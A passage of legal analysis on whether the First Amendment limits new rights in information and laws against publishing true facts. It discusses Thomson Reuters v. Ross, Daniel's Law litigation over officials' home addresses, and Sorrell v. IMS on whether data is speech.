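Here the Court did reason from property, and about a right that Congress had recently created. *Eldred* also cites the case, though only as a comparison, directly after approving copyright. Despite the property label, Powell still asked whether the law restricted speech more than necessary to serve a substantial government interest, which is close to intermediate scrutiny. He answered that the group could hold the same games and say whatever it liked about them, so long as it sold them under another name. Brennan replied in dissent that no other word carried the same political meaning. A right in a fact restricts speech more than this right in a name did, because a speaker can choose another name, but a newspaper that may not report that a bank has failed has no other way to tell its readers.

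*Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977) involved the right of publicity, a state right. Hugo Zacchini was shot from a cannon into a net in an act that lasted about 15 seconds. A television reporter filmed all of it at an Ohio fair after Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the news. Zacchini sued, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not protect the station. Justice Byron White compared the right of publicity to copyright and patent because it encourages performers to invest in acts that people want to see.

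The ruling supports the case for new rights in information because Ohio had protected something that federal copyright did not necessarily cover, and the Court accepted an economic reason for it. Supporters of laws against digital replicas of people's voices and faces rely on it. But White noted that the station remained free to report the newsworthy facts about the act, and that Zacchini wanted payment, not an order keeping the film off the air. The Ohio right therefore had the same limit the Court later praised in *Eldred*.

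*Vidal v. Elster* (2024) gives some support to the case for new rights in information. Steve Elster wanted to register the phrase "Trump too small" as a trademark for shirts, and the trademark office refused because federal law bars registering a living person's name without consent. The law was content-based because the refusal depended on what the phrase said. All nine justices still upheld it, and the majority did not apply heightened scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that trademark law has always had to look at content, has long existed alongside the First Amendment, and has a tradition of restricting names.

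So some content-based rules about intellectual property escape strict scrutiny. But the government had only declined to give Elster an exclusive right, and he could still sell his shirts. Thomas's reliance on tradition also favors old rules over new ones. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the result but objected to deciding the case by history. She would have asked whether the restriction was reasonable in light of the trademark system's purposes. Her approach leaves more room for novel rules, though she proposed it for trademark registration, not for laws that prohibit speech.

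### Arguments over new rights

Yochai Benkler, a law professor, took the title of "Free as the Air to Common Use" (1999) from Brandeis's dissent. Congress had just forbidden people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works and was considering bills to protect databases. Benkler argued that a law giving one person an exclusive right in information forbids everyone else to use or communicate it, so the First Amendment should apply when the legislature creates the right as well as when a court enforces it. He predicted that stronger rights would favor companies that already own large stocks of films or data, because they can reuse their own material for free while amateurs and newcomers, who have to borrow, must pay more. The public would then be left with fewer and more similar speakers.

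A homeowner can remove a protester from the lawn, but the protester can say the same words on the sidewalk, whereas a right in information applies on the sidewalk too. This difference answers one objection to Benkler, that every property right restricts somebody's speech.

Volokh first questioned the ownership of facts in his work on privacy. His "Freedom of Speech and Intellectual Property" (2003), published soon after *Eldred*, treats each intellectual property right as a speech restriction that needs its own justification, so the approval of copyright does not carry over to the rest. Two other decisions named in its subtitle bear on those rights. *44 Liquormart* (1996) struck down a ban on advertising liquor prices. That ruling casts doubt on trademark rules that forbid truthful uses that confuse nobody. *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) protected broadcasters who aired a call that others had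 illegally recorded. It raises the question of whether a company can sue people who repeat a trade secret but did nothing wrong to learn it.

The best defense of new rights begins with the economic reason that *Eldred* and *Zacchini* accepted, and it works whether or not information is called property. The reason, much like Pitney's in 1918, is that if nobody can charge for information that is expensive to gather, less of it will exist for anyone to talk about. Under this defense, a right's novelty should not count against it, because copyright in photographs was once new too. A legislature could also limit the right by protecting news for only a few hours, letting rivals gather the same facts themselves, and exempting commentary and research. Speakers would lose some convenience but would still have every fact. Richard Epstein, a law professor, made a broader claim in his 2000 reply to Volokh,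 "Privacy, Publication, and the First Amendment", that speech should follow the same rules of property and contract as other activities.

The economic defense is persuasive for some of the developer's five collections but hardly at all for others. A short hot news right would have a purpose much like copyright's. Home addresses and faces would exist without any reward to the people they belong to, so a right in those facts would need a different justification, such as preventing harm. Even a hot news right would cover facts for as long as it lasted, so it would lack the limit that mattered most in *Eldred*. A court would probably have to review it under an ordinary First Amendment test, as Powell did with the Olympic law. A right lasting a few hours against direct competitors might pass.

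### Westlaw's headnotes and the limits of copyright

If copyright is exempt from First Amendment review because it leaves facts and ideas free to use, that exemption depends heavily on how firmly judges enforce this limit. The first federal appeals court to rule on copying for AI training had to apply that limit in a case about statements of law.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Court opinions are free for anyone to copy, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries that each state one point of law from an opinion. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described how a startup called Ross used them to train a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million opinions. Ross hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each with a legal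 question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff turned thousands of headnotes into questions because that made the questions easy to frame.

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, found copying so obvious in 2,243 of them that no jury was needed. For each of those headnotes, the question closely followed the headnote and differed from the opinion. Two years earlier he had thought a jury should decide whether headnotes were original. He changed his mind because he concluded that choosing which words to keep is creative, and he compared the editor to a sculptor, who owns the statue though not the marble. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware and neighboring states, affirmed his decision.

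The appeals court found that the headnotes met the low originality standard from *Feist* because editors had to decide which point to cover and which facts to include, and then describe the point accurately in a summary that could stand alone. Bibas had gone further, saying that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion was original. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the appeals court left that question open because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

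The harder issue was merger. Samuelson's *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine* explains that when an idea can in practice be expressed in only one or a few ways, courts may treat the words as merged with the idea and protect neither. The doctrine matters for free speech because it covers cases where a person cannot state a fact without using someone else's wording. An essay published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, argues that courts should apply merger more generously for this reason.

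Bibas rejected Ross's merger defense in a few lines, reasoning that a point of law can be expressed in many ways, and the defense failed again on appeal. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen objected that the court "gets merger wrong". Bibas's hypothetical headnote shows why critics worry. It defines originality in copyright as independent creation plus a minimal degree of creativity. An accurate one-sentence statement of that rule can hardly omit either element or stray far from that wording. If a company can own the sentence, people stating the law will have to avoid it.

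Thomson Reuters has a good answer to the merger objection for the headnotes in dispute. Judge Bibas picked only those whose wording differed from the court's, so there was always at least one other way to make the point, and Ross could have quoted the opinion. Critics can respond that two or three ways is still a small number, and that the court's own sentence may be too long or too tied to its facts to serve as a question. The critics seem right about the shortest statements of law, but the editors had real choices in writing longer headnotes, which combine a rule with selected facts. The objection also matters under the First Amendment, because the weaker merger becomes, the less copyright can rely on its own limits to satisfy that amendment.

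Ross also claimed fair use, since its users saw only passages from public opinions, never headnotes. The appeals court replied that Ross and Westlaw used headnotes for the same ultimate purpose, helping researchers find law. It called Ross's use "minimally transformative" at best, meaning that it gave the copied work little new purpose. Ross had also advertised itself as a rival to Westlaw, so the copying threatened Westlaw's own market. In earlier cases, courts had let programmers copy software to reach functional parts that copyright does not protect. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", the court wrote, and Ross needed no such access because it already had the opinions.

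The two courts differed on the amount taken. Judge Bibas counted this factor for Ross because no headnote reached the public. The appeals court held that Ross had taken more than it needed, although Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The appeals court's approach is worse for AI developers, who copy whole works in training even when their models never repeat them. A developer that copies news articles to extract the facts has a better argument than Ross if only one newspaper has the story, because no free source contains those facts. The developer would still have to show that its product does not replace the newspaper.

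US law on generative AI, which produces new text or images, remains unsettled. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted before the argument that Ross's system, unlike generative ones, wrote nothing, and that it copied material that was not very creative and competed directly with its source. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models in June 2025. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not proved harm to their market, but he suggested that better evidence could defeat fair use in many cases. No appeals court had reviewed a generative system when *Ross* was decided. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative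 AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the view of copyright owners who expect the reasoning to spread. The next major test is a group of suits against OpenAI in New York, where the Justice Department filed a statement of interest on September 1, 2026, according to the law professor Matthew Sag.

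## Can the government punish someone for publishing a true fact lawfully obtained?

Copyright law can be defended on the ground that it leaves facts free to repeat, but a law that forbids publishing a fact cannot. In five leading Supreme Court cases since 1975 on whether the government could punish someone for publishing true information, the publisher won each time. The Court has avoided saying, however, that the First Amendment protects every true publication. States are now testing how far they can go with laws that hide the home addresses of judges and police officers, and courts disagree about those laws.

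### How the Supreme Court built the rule

Georgia made it a crime to publish a rape victim's name. *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) involved a 17-year-old victim who had died. A television reporter covering a hearing in the case read her name in the indictments, which the court clerk let him see, and his station broadcast it that day. Her father sued for invasion of privacy. The Supreme Court ruled for the station because the name appeared in court records open to the public. Justice Byron White reasoned that a state worried about privacy should keep such facts out of the public record. The Court did not decide whether a state could punish someone for publishing a private fact learned in some other way.

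In the next case, the *Virginian-Pilot* accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a named judge. Virginia law made the commission's proceedings secret, and a court fined the newspaper's owner $500. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978). Virginia had good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting judges from baseless complaints, but most states with similar commissions did not need to prosecute outsiders. The Court left open whether a state may punish the insider who leaks, or someone who gets the information illegally and then publishes it.

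*Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) gave the rule its name and its usual wording. A 14-year-old shot a classmate dead at a junior high school in West Virginia. Reporters learned his name by listening to the police radio and asking witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. Two newspapers printed it, and a grand jury indicted them under a law that forbade newspapers to name young offenders without a judge's permission. The Court held, as *Cohen* later restated, that a state may punish such a publication only when necessary to further an interest "of the highest order". The state's interest in helping young offenders reform by keeping them anonymous did not meet that standard. The law also protected his anonymity poorly, because it did not apply to broadcasters and three radio stations had already named him. Chief Justice Warren Burger called the holding narrow and noted that the case raised no question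 of privacy.

Privacy was the central issue in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). A woman told a Florida sheriff's department that a man had robbed and raped her. The department put a report with her full name in its press room, and a trainee reporter copied it. *The Florida Star* printed the name in a one-paragraph item, against its own policy. A man then phoned the woman's mother and threatened to rape her daughter again. The woman moved, changed her telephone number and sought police protection and counseling. Florida law forbade any "instrument of mass communication" to publish the name of a victim of a sexual offense, and a jury awarded her $100,000.

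The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that Florida's interest was important but found three faults in how the state had pursued it. First, the government had released the name itself and could have protected the woman better by withholding it. Second, the trial judge had treated any breach of the statute as negligence, so nobody asked whether the paper had acted unreasonably or whether the community already knew the name. Third, the law covered only the mass media, although a neighbor who spread the name maliciously could do as much harm.

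White, who wrote *Cox*, dissented. He doubted that any private fact would remain protected if a rape victim could not recover damages for the publication of her name. Marshall answered that the Court had not gone that far, and that a state might still punish such a publication under a law that avoided these faults. His reply is fair as doctrine, but it has given victims little practical help, because a state has to fix all three faults and still show that punishing the publisher is necessary.

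*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) protected people who disclosed information that someone else had obtained illegally. During a pay dispute in Pennsylvania, an unknown person recorded a cellphone call in which the president of a teachers' union talked of going to school board members' homes "to blow off their front porches". Jack Yocum, who led a local taxpayers' group, found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Fred Vopper, a radio host, who played it on air. Federal wiretap law forbade anyone to disclose a call if they had reason to know it had been illegally intercepted. The Court held, six to three, that Congress could not apply this ban to people who had played no part in the interception and were passing on information of public concern. It gave Yocum the same protection as the broadcasters, which is useful to a data company that does not look much like a newspaper.

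Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, joined on narrower grounds. They stressed that the speakers had raised the possibility of physical harm to others, and so had little legitimate interest in keeping that part of the call private. The Court declined to decide whether the government could punish the disclosure of trade secrets or "domestic gossip". Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that the ruling would reduce speech, because people who fear eavesdroppers talk less freely. That is the strongest free speech argument for a privacy law, though it applies far better to conversations than to addresses in a public register.

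### Keeping a record closed

In *Cox*, White advised states to keep private facts out of open records, and the First Amendment generally lets them do so. *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999) concerned a company that sold the names and addresses of newly arrested people to lawyers, insurers, drug counselors and driving schools. California began requiring anyone who asked for an arrested person's address to declare, under penalty of perjury, that the request was for one of several listed purposes, such as journalism or scholarship, and that nobody would use the address to sell anything. The company argued that the law restricted commercial speech.

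The Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two. Rehnquist wrote that California was only refusing to hand over information in its own files, which it could have withheld from everyone, and was not stopping the company from sharing information it already had. Because the company had attacked the law as written and had not tried to obtain addresses under it, the Court left room for a narrower challenge. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a state that gives an address to journalists but withholds it from advertisers is discriminating against a kind of speech. Justice Antonin Scalia, who voted with the majority, thought that a law that put the information in the public domain through the press but denied it to other speakers might in effect be a speech restriction.

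The distinction matters because a state has much more freedom before it releases a fact than afterward. A county clerk can remove judges' addresses from the online property register without having to show an interest of the highest order. Once a company has lawfully copied the register, a law that orders it to stay silent faces the *Daily Mail* rule. (In *Sorrell*, the Court distinguished *United Reporting* because the pharmacies already held the records that Vermont restricted.)

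This approach is meant to protect publishers, but it can encourage states to release less information, because the surest way for a state to protect one person's privacy is to close a record to everybody, including reporters and home buyers. Devine (2026) argues in *The Price of Fear*, an opinion column attacking New Jersey's law, that transparency in real estate records has suffered most.

### Facts of purely private concern

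The *Daily Mail* rule protects information about "a matter of public significance". The Supreme Court said more about what falls outside that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a case about a false statement. A credit-reporting agency told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, when a former employee of the contractor had filed. The agency had paid a high school student to check bankruptcy filings, and nobody had verified the student's report. A jury awarded the contractor $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

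If the libel had involved a matter of public concern, the First Amendment would have required proof that the agency knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth before a jury could award punitive damages. The Court upheld the award without that proof. Justice Lewis Powell's lead opinion reasoned that the report interested only the agency and a few customers, who had agreed to keep it confidential. He wrote that the First Amendment protects speech on purely private matters, but less than speech on public matters.

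Powell was writing about a falsehood, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., extended the lower protection to true private facts in *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001). The Federal Trade Commission had barred a credit bureau from selling marketers lists of people selected by their borrowing, such as those with car loans. The court relied on *Dun & Bradstreet*, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban.

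The outcome depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the information. In *Florida Star*, Marshall asked whether the article as a whole concerned a matter of public significance, and a violent crime plainly did, even if readers had no need of the victim's name. A newspaper can usually connect a private detail to a public story. A company that sells a million addresses has no such story, so its best argument is that some of its buyers' uses will concern the public. The central dispute in the cases about officials' homes is also whether a judge should describe a home address as one fact or as part of a public controversy.

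### New Jersey's law after a killing

In July 2020, a lawyer who wanted to kill Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, found her home address online. He went to the house, shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and seriously wounded her husband. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that November. It covers current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, along with close relatives who live with them.

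A covered person may send a company written notice to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number. If the company doesn't comply within ten business days, the person can sue for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees and a court order. Punitive damages require proof that the company acted willfully or recklessly. According to the Third Circuit in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), "disclose" includes making an address available in a database, even if nobody looks it up.

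People can also transfer their claims. About 19,000 of them subscribed to Atlas Data Privacy, which helps them send notices, sues companies that do not comply and shares the damages. It has sued the property site Zillow, Thomson Reuters, data brokers and marketing companies. If Atlas proved one violation per subscriber against a single company, the minimum award would be about $19 million. Several of the police and correctional officers who sued alongside Atlas allege that people stalked or threatened them at home, and that in at least two cases the culprit found the address on a data broker's website.

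The companies asked a federal court to dismiss the suits because the law violated the First Amendment on its face. All the federal judges in New Jersey recused themselves, so the case went to Judge Harvey Bartle from Pennsylvania. In 2024 he agreed that the law restricts speech based on its content. But he classified it as a privacy statute, applied the *Florida Star* test instead of ordinary strict scrutiny, and upheld the law. To avoid a constitutional problem, he assumed that New Jersey's courts would require proof of negligence.

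Bartle's privacy label supports his result less than it first seems to, because the Florida statute also protected privacy and still failed the same test. The better argument is that an address expresses no opinion, so the state can hardly be suppressing an idea by hiding an address. The Supreme Court has sometimes relaxed strict scrutiny where there is no realistic chance that officials are suppressing ideas.

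Meanwhile, a New Jersey journalist, Charles Kratovil, had brought a case about an address that did matter to a public debate. He edited a local news site in New Brunswick and learned that the city's police director was registered to vote in Cape May, about a two-hour drive away. He got the full address from election officials through a public records request. After he spoke about it at a city council meeting and handed out copies of the record, the director sent him a notice under Daniel's Law. Kratovil sued for a ruling that he could publish the address.

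In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court applied the *Daily Mail* rule and upheld the law as applied to Kratovil. The state had an interest of the highest order in protecting officials from attack, and Kratovil could still tell readers that the police director lived in Cape May. His best reply is that the full address lets readers check the story themselves instead of trusting the reporter. Losing that check is a real loss, but a small one in his case because nobody seriously disputed where the director lived. The loss would be larger if an official denied living out of town, or if a corruption story were about a judge's particular house.

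### Liability without fault

Kratovil knew whose address he wanted to publish, but a company with millions of records might miss a notice through no fault of its own. The Atlas companies based their appeal on that difference. In September 2025, the Third Circuit, which also covers New Jersey, postponed its decision and asked the state's highest court whether the law requires proof of any mental state, such as negligence.

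Judge Stephanos Bibas, who also wrote the trial ruling on Westlaw's headnotes, explained why automatic liability matters under the First Amendment. *Florida Star* had treated it as a sign that a law reaches too far. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Supreme Court required proof of recklessness so that people would not stay silent for fear of accidentally breaking the law. Bibas reasoned that if speakers need that safeguard when the law punishes unprotected speech, they may need it even more when the law restricts protected speech.

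He also gave the opposing argument, that Daniel's Law may discourage little speech beyond its target because it is easy to tell whether something is a covered person's address. But ten business days may be too short to process many notices, and a nervous company might delete more than it has to.

On August 12, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that the law requires no proof of fault for actual damages (Pierre-Louis, 2026). The legislature had required willful or reckless conduct for punitive damages but included no such requirement in the provision on actual damages. The 2020 law had applied only when a reasonable person would expect the disclosure to expose someone to harassment or harm. Legislators deleted that condition in 2022, when they added the ten-day period.

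The state's attorney general argued that giving a company notice and time to comply amounts to a negligence rule. The court disagreed, noting that a company could take reasonable care and still miss the deadline if it received a large number of notices at once. The justices left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit.

First Amendment experts thought the answer had probably doomed the law, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*. The attorney general's office said it would keep defending the law, Wildstein (2026) reported in *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault*. The Third Circuit refused in September 2026 to pause discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, while it was still considering the First Amendment challenge, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases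 Amid Appeal*.

The experts' prediction is reasonable, but the state still has a serious argument. The state court decided only that notice is not a mental state under New Jersey law, so the Third Circuit can still consider whether notice and ten business days to comply make the law narrow enough. *The Florida Star* became liable as soon as it printed the name, whereas a company covered by Daniel's Law can avoid liability by acting on a letter that identifies the address.

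Other features of the law weaken the state's case. Since 2022, a covered person has not had to show that the disclosure created any danger, and in 2023 the legislature amended the law to say that a court "shall", rather than "may", award damages. Two state senators want to extend the law to judges and police officers from other states, according to Devine, which would lengthen the list of addresses a company must track.

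Even if automatic damages are unconstitutional, the court could uphold the power to order a company to remove an address. Such an order governs the company's future conduct, so the lack of a fault requirement matters less. The legislature could also save the damages provision by excusing companies that made reasonable efforts to comply.

### West Virginia's version

West Virginia passed its own Daniel's Law in 2021, modeled closely on the original text of New Jersey's. The two laws now differ in ways that matter under the *Daily Mail* rule.

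| | New Jersey (current text) | West Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| What makes disclosure unlawful | Continuing after a written notice and ten business days | Disclosing without the official's written permission |
| Risk the official must show | None | A reasonable person would expect harassment or harm |
| Proof of fault for basic damages | None | No proof that the company knew it was breaking the law |
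| Outcome so far | Upheld in *Kratovil* and by the federal trial court; federal appeal pending in September 2026 | Struck down by both federal courts |

Michael Jackson, a retired law enforcement officer, brought class actions in 2024 against Whitepages and other companies that sell personal information. According to Foretek's *Ex-Law Officer Urges 4th Circ. To Uphold W.Va. Privacy Law* (2026), he argued that West Virginia's privacy law regulates speech "integral" to criminal conduct. Courts allow the government to punish speech that forms part of a crime, such as hiring a killer. But publishing an address in a directory is not taking part in a crime that a reader may later commit, so Jackson was asking for a much wider exception.

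Judge Michael Urbanski struck down West Virginia's law in August 2025. He found that strict scrutiny applied whether or not the *Daily Mail* cases governed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses* (2025). This approach avoids the argument over whether an address has public significance, since a content-based law must be narrowly tailored either way. He also contrasted the law with New Jersey's, whose notice requirement had been critical to the result in *Kratovil*, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Moonwalks Over West Virginia's Daniel's Law*.

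Press groups supported the companies on appeal. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which gives journalists legal help, filed a brief for them. In its summary of the case, *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026), the group objects that the law has no exemption for news reporting. A reporter investigating whether a sheriff lives in the county that elected him would need the sheriff's written permission to print his address, at least where a reasonable person would foresee harassment.

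On October 27, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for West Virginia and neighboring states, affirmed the decision. According to Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials' personal data*, the judges found that the law restricts speech because of its content and makes companies liable in too many circumstances. The law requires no warning before a lawsuit and has no knowledge standard. The judges also considered it notably different from similar laws in more than a dozen other states.

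The companies in New Jersey can cite the Fourth Circuit's ruling on content and on fault, but New Jersey can answer that its law requires the notice that West Virginia's lacked. The safest law of this kind would require both notice, as New Jersey's does, and a real risk of harm, as West Virginia's did, and would exempt news. The dispute may also reach another appeals court, since the people-search company Spokeo sued Connecticut in September 2026.

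### Home addresses in the developer's files

If a county puts its property register online without conditions, the developer lawfully obtained the home addresses in its second collection. *Cox* and *Florida Star* then make it hard for a state to punish the developer for repeating what the government released.

In 2010, the Fourth Circuit went a long way in that direction in a case about information more sensitive than an address. Betty Ostergren ran a website that criticized Virginia for putting land records online with people's Social Security numbers in them. She posted some of those records, including ones with officials' numbers, to support her criticism. Virginia law forbade intentionally communicating another person's number to the public. In an opinion by Judge Allyson Duncan, the court held that the state could not punish her for posting records that it had made public without removing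 the numbers. The developer cannot claim all of this protection, because a bulk collection of addresses isn't published to support a political argument, as Ostergren's records were.

How the developer got the records could also weaken its position. A county might release addresses only to people who promise not to use them commercially, as California did with the addresses of arrested people. A developer that signs the promise and then sells the list has not obtained the addresses lawfully in any ordinary sense, and under *United Reporting* the county could have refused to give it the list at all.

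The developer's argument is weakest for ordinary residents, because their addresses are rarely part of any public debate. A court that follows *Trans Union* may therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to a law against selling those addresses in bulk, while a court that follows *Urbanski* would apply strict scrutiny to a law that specifically bans publishing addresses. The companies in New Jersey conceded that protecting officials from violence is a compelling interest, but a state would struggle to show an equally strong interest for every resident, since most face no threat. The state might do better with a law requiring consent before anyone collects the data, though that raises separate questions because it restricts gathering as well as publishing.

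A developer that receives a notice under New Jersey's law can easily delete the official's address from a stored file, but it cannot simply find the address in a trained model's weights and erase it. Retraining would probably take longer than the ten business days the law allows, so the developer would more likely try to block the address from the model's answers. The law covers "otherwise making available" an address, which could include a chatbot that gives it to anyone who asks. A filter that works most of the time would not protect the developer from damages for the answers it missed, since New Jersey's court has held that reasonable care is no defense. The developer would have a stronger argument than Zillow that the deadline is too demanding, because the Atlas cases involve searchable records, which a company can correct one at a time.

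## Is data speech?

Newspapers, radio hosts and people-search websites offer facts to an audience. In much of the data trade, though, one company sells millions of records to another, whose computers sort them, and no human being reads more than a few. If that trade counts as speech, a law restricting it normally has to pass at least intermediate scrutiny, whereas if it is ordinary commerce, the legislature needs only a rational reason for the law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), which concerned records like those in the developer's third collection.

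### What Vermont restricted

When a pharmacy fills a prescription, it records the drug, the dose, the patient and the doctor. Many pharmacies sell these records to data miners, companies that group the prescriptions by doctor and lease the results to drug makers. Encryption hides the patients' names but not the doctors'. The drug makers then send sales representatives, called detailers, to recommend their products to doctors.

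In the First Circuit's *IMS Health, Inc. v. Ayotte* (2008), a case about a similar law in New Hampshire, Judge Bruce Selya wrote that two data miners alone handled several billion prescriptions a year and that the average primary care doctor dealt with at least 28 detailers a week. A detailer who had seen a doctor's prescribing record knew whether the doctor favored a rival's drug or liked to try new ones, and could plan the visit around that. Companies mainly used detailers to promote brand-name drugs, because generic drugs earned too little to pay for the visits. Legislators in several New England states thought the practice was making medicine more expensive.

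In 2007, Vermont barred pharmacies and insurers from selling records that identified a doctor, or letting anyone use them to market drugs, unless the doctor consented. Drug companies also needed the doctor's consent to use the records for marketing. Other people could still use them. The law had exceptions for health care research, for insurers checking whether doctors followed their lists of preferred drugs, for educational messages to patients and for law enforcement. The same act funded a program to teach doctors about cheaper treatments. In the act's findings, the legislature wrote that the goals of drug marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state".

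### Beef jerky

New Hampshire's law, passed a year before Vermont's, reached an appeals court first. The data miners argued that they were like a newspaper because they collected, analyzed and sold information. Judge Selya answered that information had become a commodity in their hands. He said they were asking the court to treat any regulation of their product as a restriction on speech because the product was information "instead of, say, beef jerky".

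Selya accepted that the First Amendment can protect dry facts. But courts have long allowed laws against price-fixing agreements and against employers' promises of benefits during union elections, although people can break those laws only by using words. Selya thought that such laws escape First Amendment review because they mainly regulate conduct and the words involved convey little of value, and he put New Hampshire's law in the same class. The data miners could still gather and study the records and sell them to anyone who would not use them for detailing. The law only barred their most profitable customers from that use, and a seller has no constitutional right to a market. He therefore asked only whether the law was rational, which the data miners conceded, and added that it would also pass intermediate scrutiny.

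No drug company, detailer or doctor had sued, so Selya had already refused to consider their rights and limited the case to the data miners' purchases and sales.

The Second Circuit then struck down Vermont's law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* described as functionally identical. The Supreme Court took the Vermont case to settle the disagreement. This time an association of brand-name drug makers was among the challengers, so the case involved the marketers' own speech.

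### The majority and the dissent

The Court ruled against Vermont 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that a university could obtain the records to argue for generic drugs, while a detailer could not obtain them to argue for a brand-name drug. The law's restrictions therefore depended on what was said and who said it, and the legislature's findings showed that the law targeted one side of an argument. Kennedy concluded that it burdened "disfavored speech by disfavored speakers" and that heightened scrutiny applied. He did not choose between strict scrutiny and the commercial speech test, because Vermont lost under either.

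Vermont defended the law as a protection for doctors' privacy. Kennedy was willing to assume that doctors have an interest in keeping their prescribing confidential, but he thought this law hardly served it, since pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone except marketers. Doctors could only consent and let everybody use their records, or refuse and leave the records open to speakers whose message the state liked. Doctors who felt harassed could decline to meet detailers. The state also argued that the law would improve public health and lower costs. Kennedy replied that it would do so only by making detailers less persuasive, and that the government may not restrict truthful speech because it fears the speech will persuade people.

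Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, considered Vermont's law an ordinary business regulation. It did not forbid or require anyone to say anything. Detailers could still make the same case for the same drug, and lost only a tool for choosing and shaping their sales pitch. The records existed because the government required prescriptions and made pharmacies track them, and regulators often limit the use of such information. For instance, a car dealer may check a customer's credit for a loan but may not use credit data to look for new customers.

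Breyer also argued that a business rule is not suspicious because it singles out a subject or a speaker. The Food and Drug Administration regulates the labels on drugs but not on furniture. It can stop a manufacturer from suggesting an unapproved use while a researcher remains free to advise doctors against that use. If every such rule triggered heightened scrutiny, he warned, judges would again be making economic policy, as they did after *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Kennedy replied by borrowing from Justice Holmes's dissent in *Lochner*, which said that the Constitution does not enact Herbert Spencer's *Social Statics*, a book in favor of minimal government. Kennedy wrote that the Constitution "does enact the First Amendment".

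The two opinions also disagreed about the facts. Breyer found no evidence that anyone in Vermont had used the records to argue for generic drugs, or that the records circulated widely, since the state's pharmacy rules already forbade giving them to unauthorized people. This weakens the majority's view that the state was helping one side of a debate. But the legislature had complained in its findings that the marketplace for ideas about medicines was one-sided, so Vermont had little chance of persuading a court that its purpose was unrelated to what detailers were telling doctors.

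### Two readings of *Sorrell*

On the broad reading of *Sorrell v. IMS*, the First Amendment protects the handling of data in general, so any law that limits it needs a serious justification. Supporters quote Justice Kennedy's statement that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". He added that facts are the starting point for much of the speech people most need, and that there was "a strong argument" that the prescription records themselves were speech. He also wrote that limiting how people may use information they possess affects their right to speak. On the day of the decision, Berin Szoka, president of the policy group TechFreedom, said in the *Szoka Statement on Supreme Court's Sorrell v. IMS* (2011) that the Court had "unequivocally" declared information to be speech.

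On the narrow reading, Vermont lost because it had singled out speakers and purposes it disliked. Supporters of this reading can quote the same pages. Vermont had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, and Kennedy wrote that there was "no need to consider that request" because the case came out the same way "even assuming" that the records were "a mere commodity". He compared the law to one that stops trade magazines from buying ink. A state that denies ink to some publishers because of what they print is restricting their speech, even though ink is not speech.

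Kennedy also suggested how a privacy law might survive. The state could have allowed sale or disclosure "in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances", he wrote, citing HIPAA, the 1996 federal health privacy law that limits what doctors, insurers and pharmacies may do with patients' records. He wrote that a statute of that type would present "quite a different case", and later added that a state with such a law "might have a stronger position".

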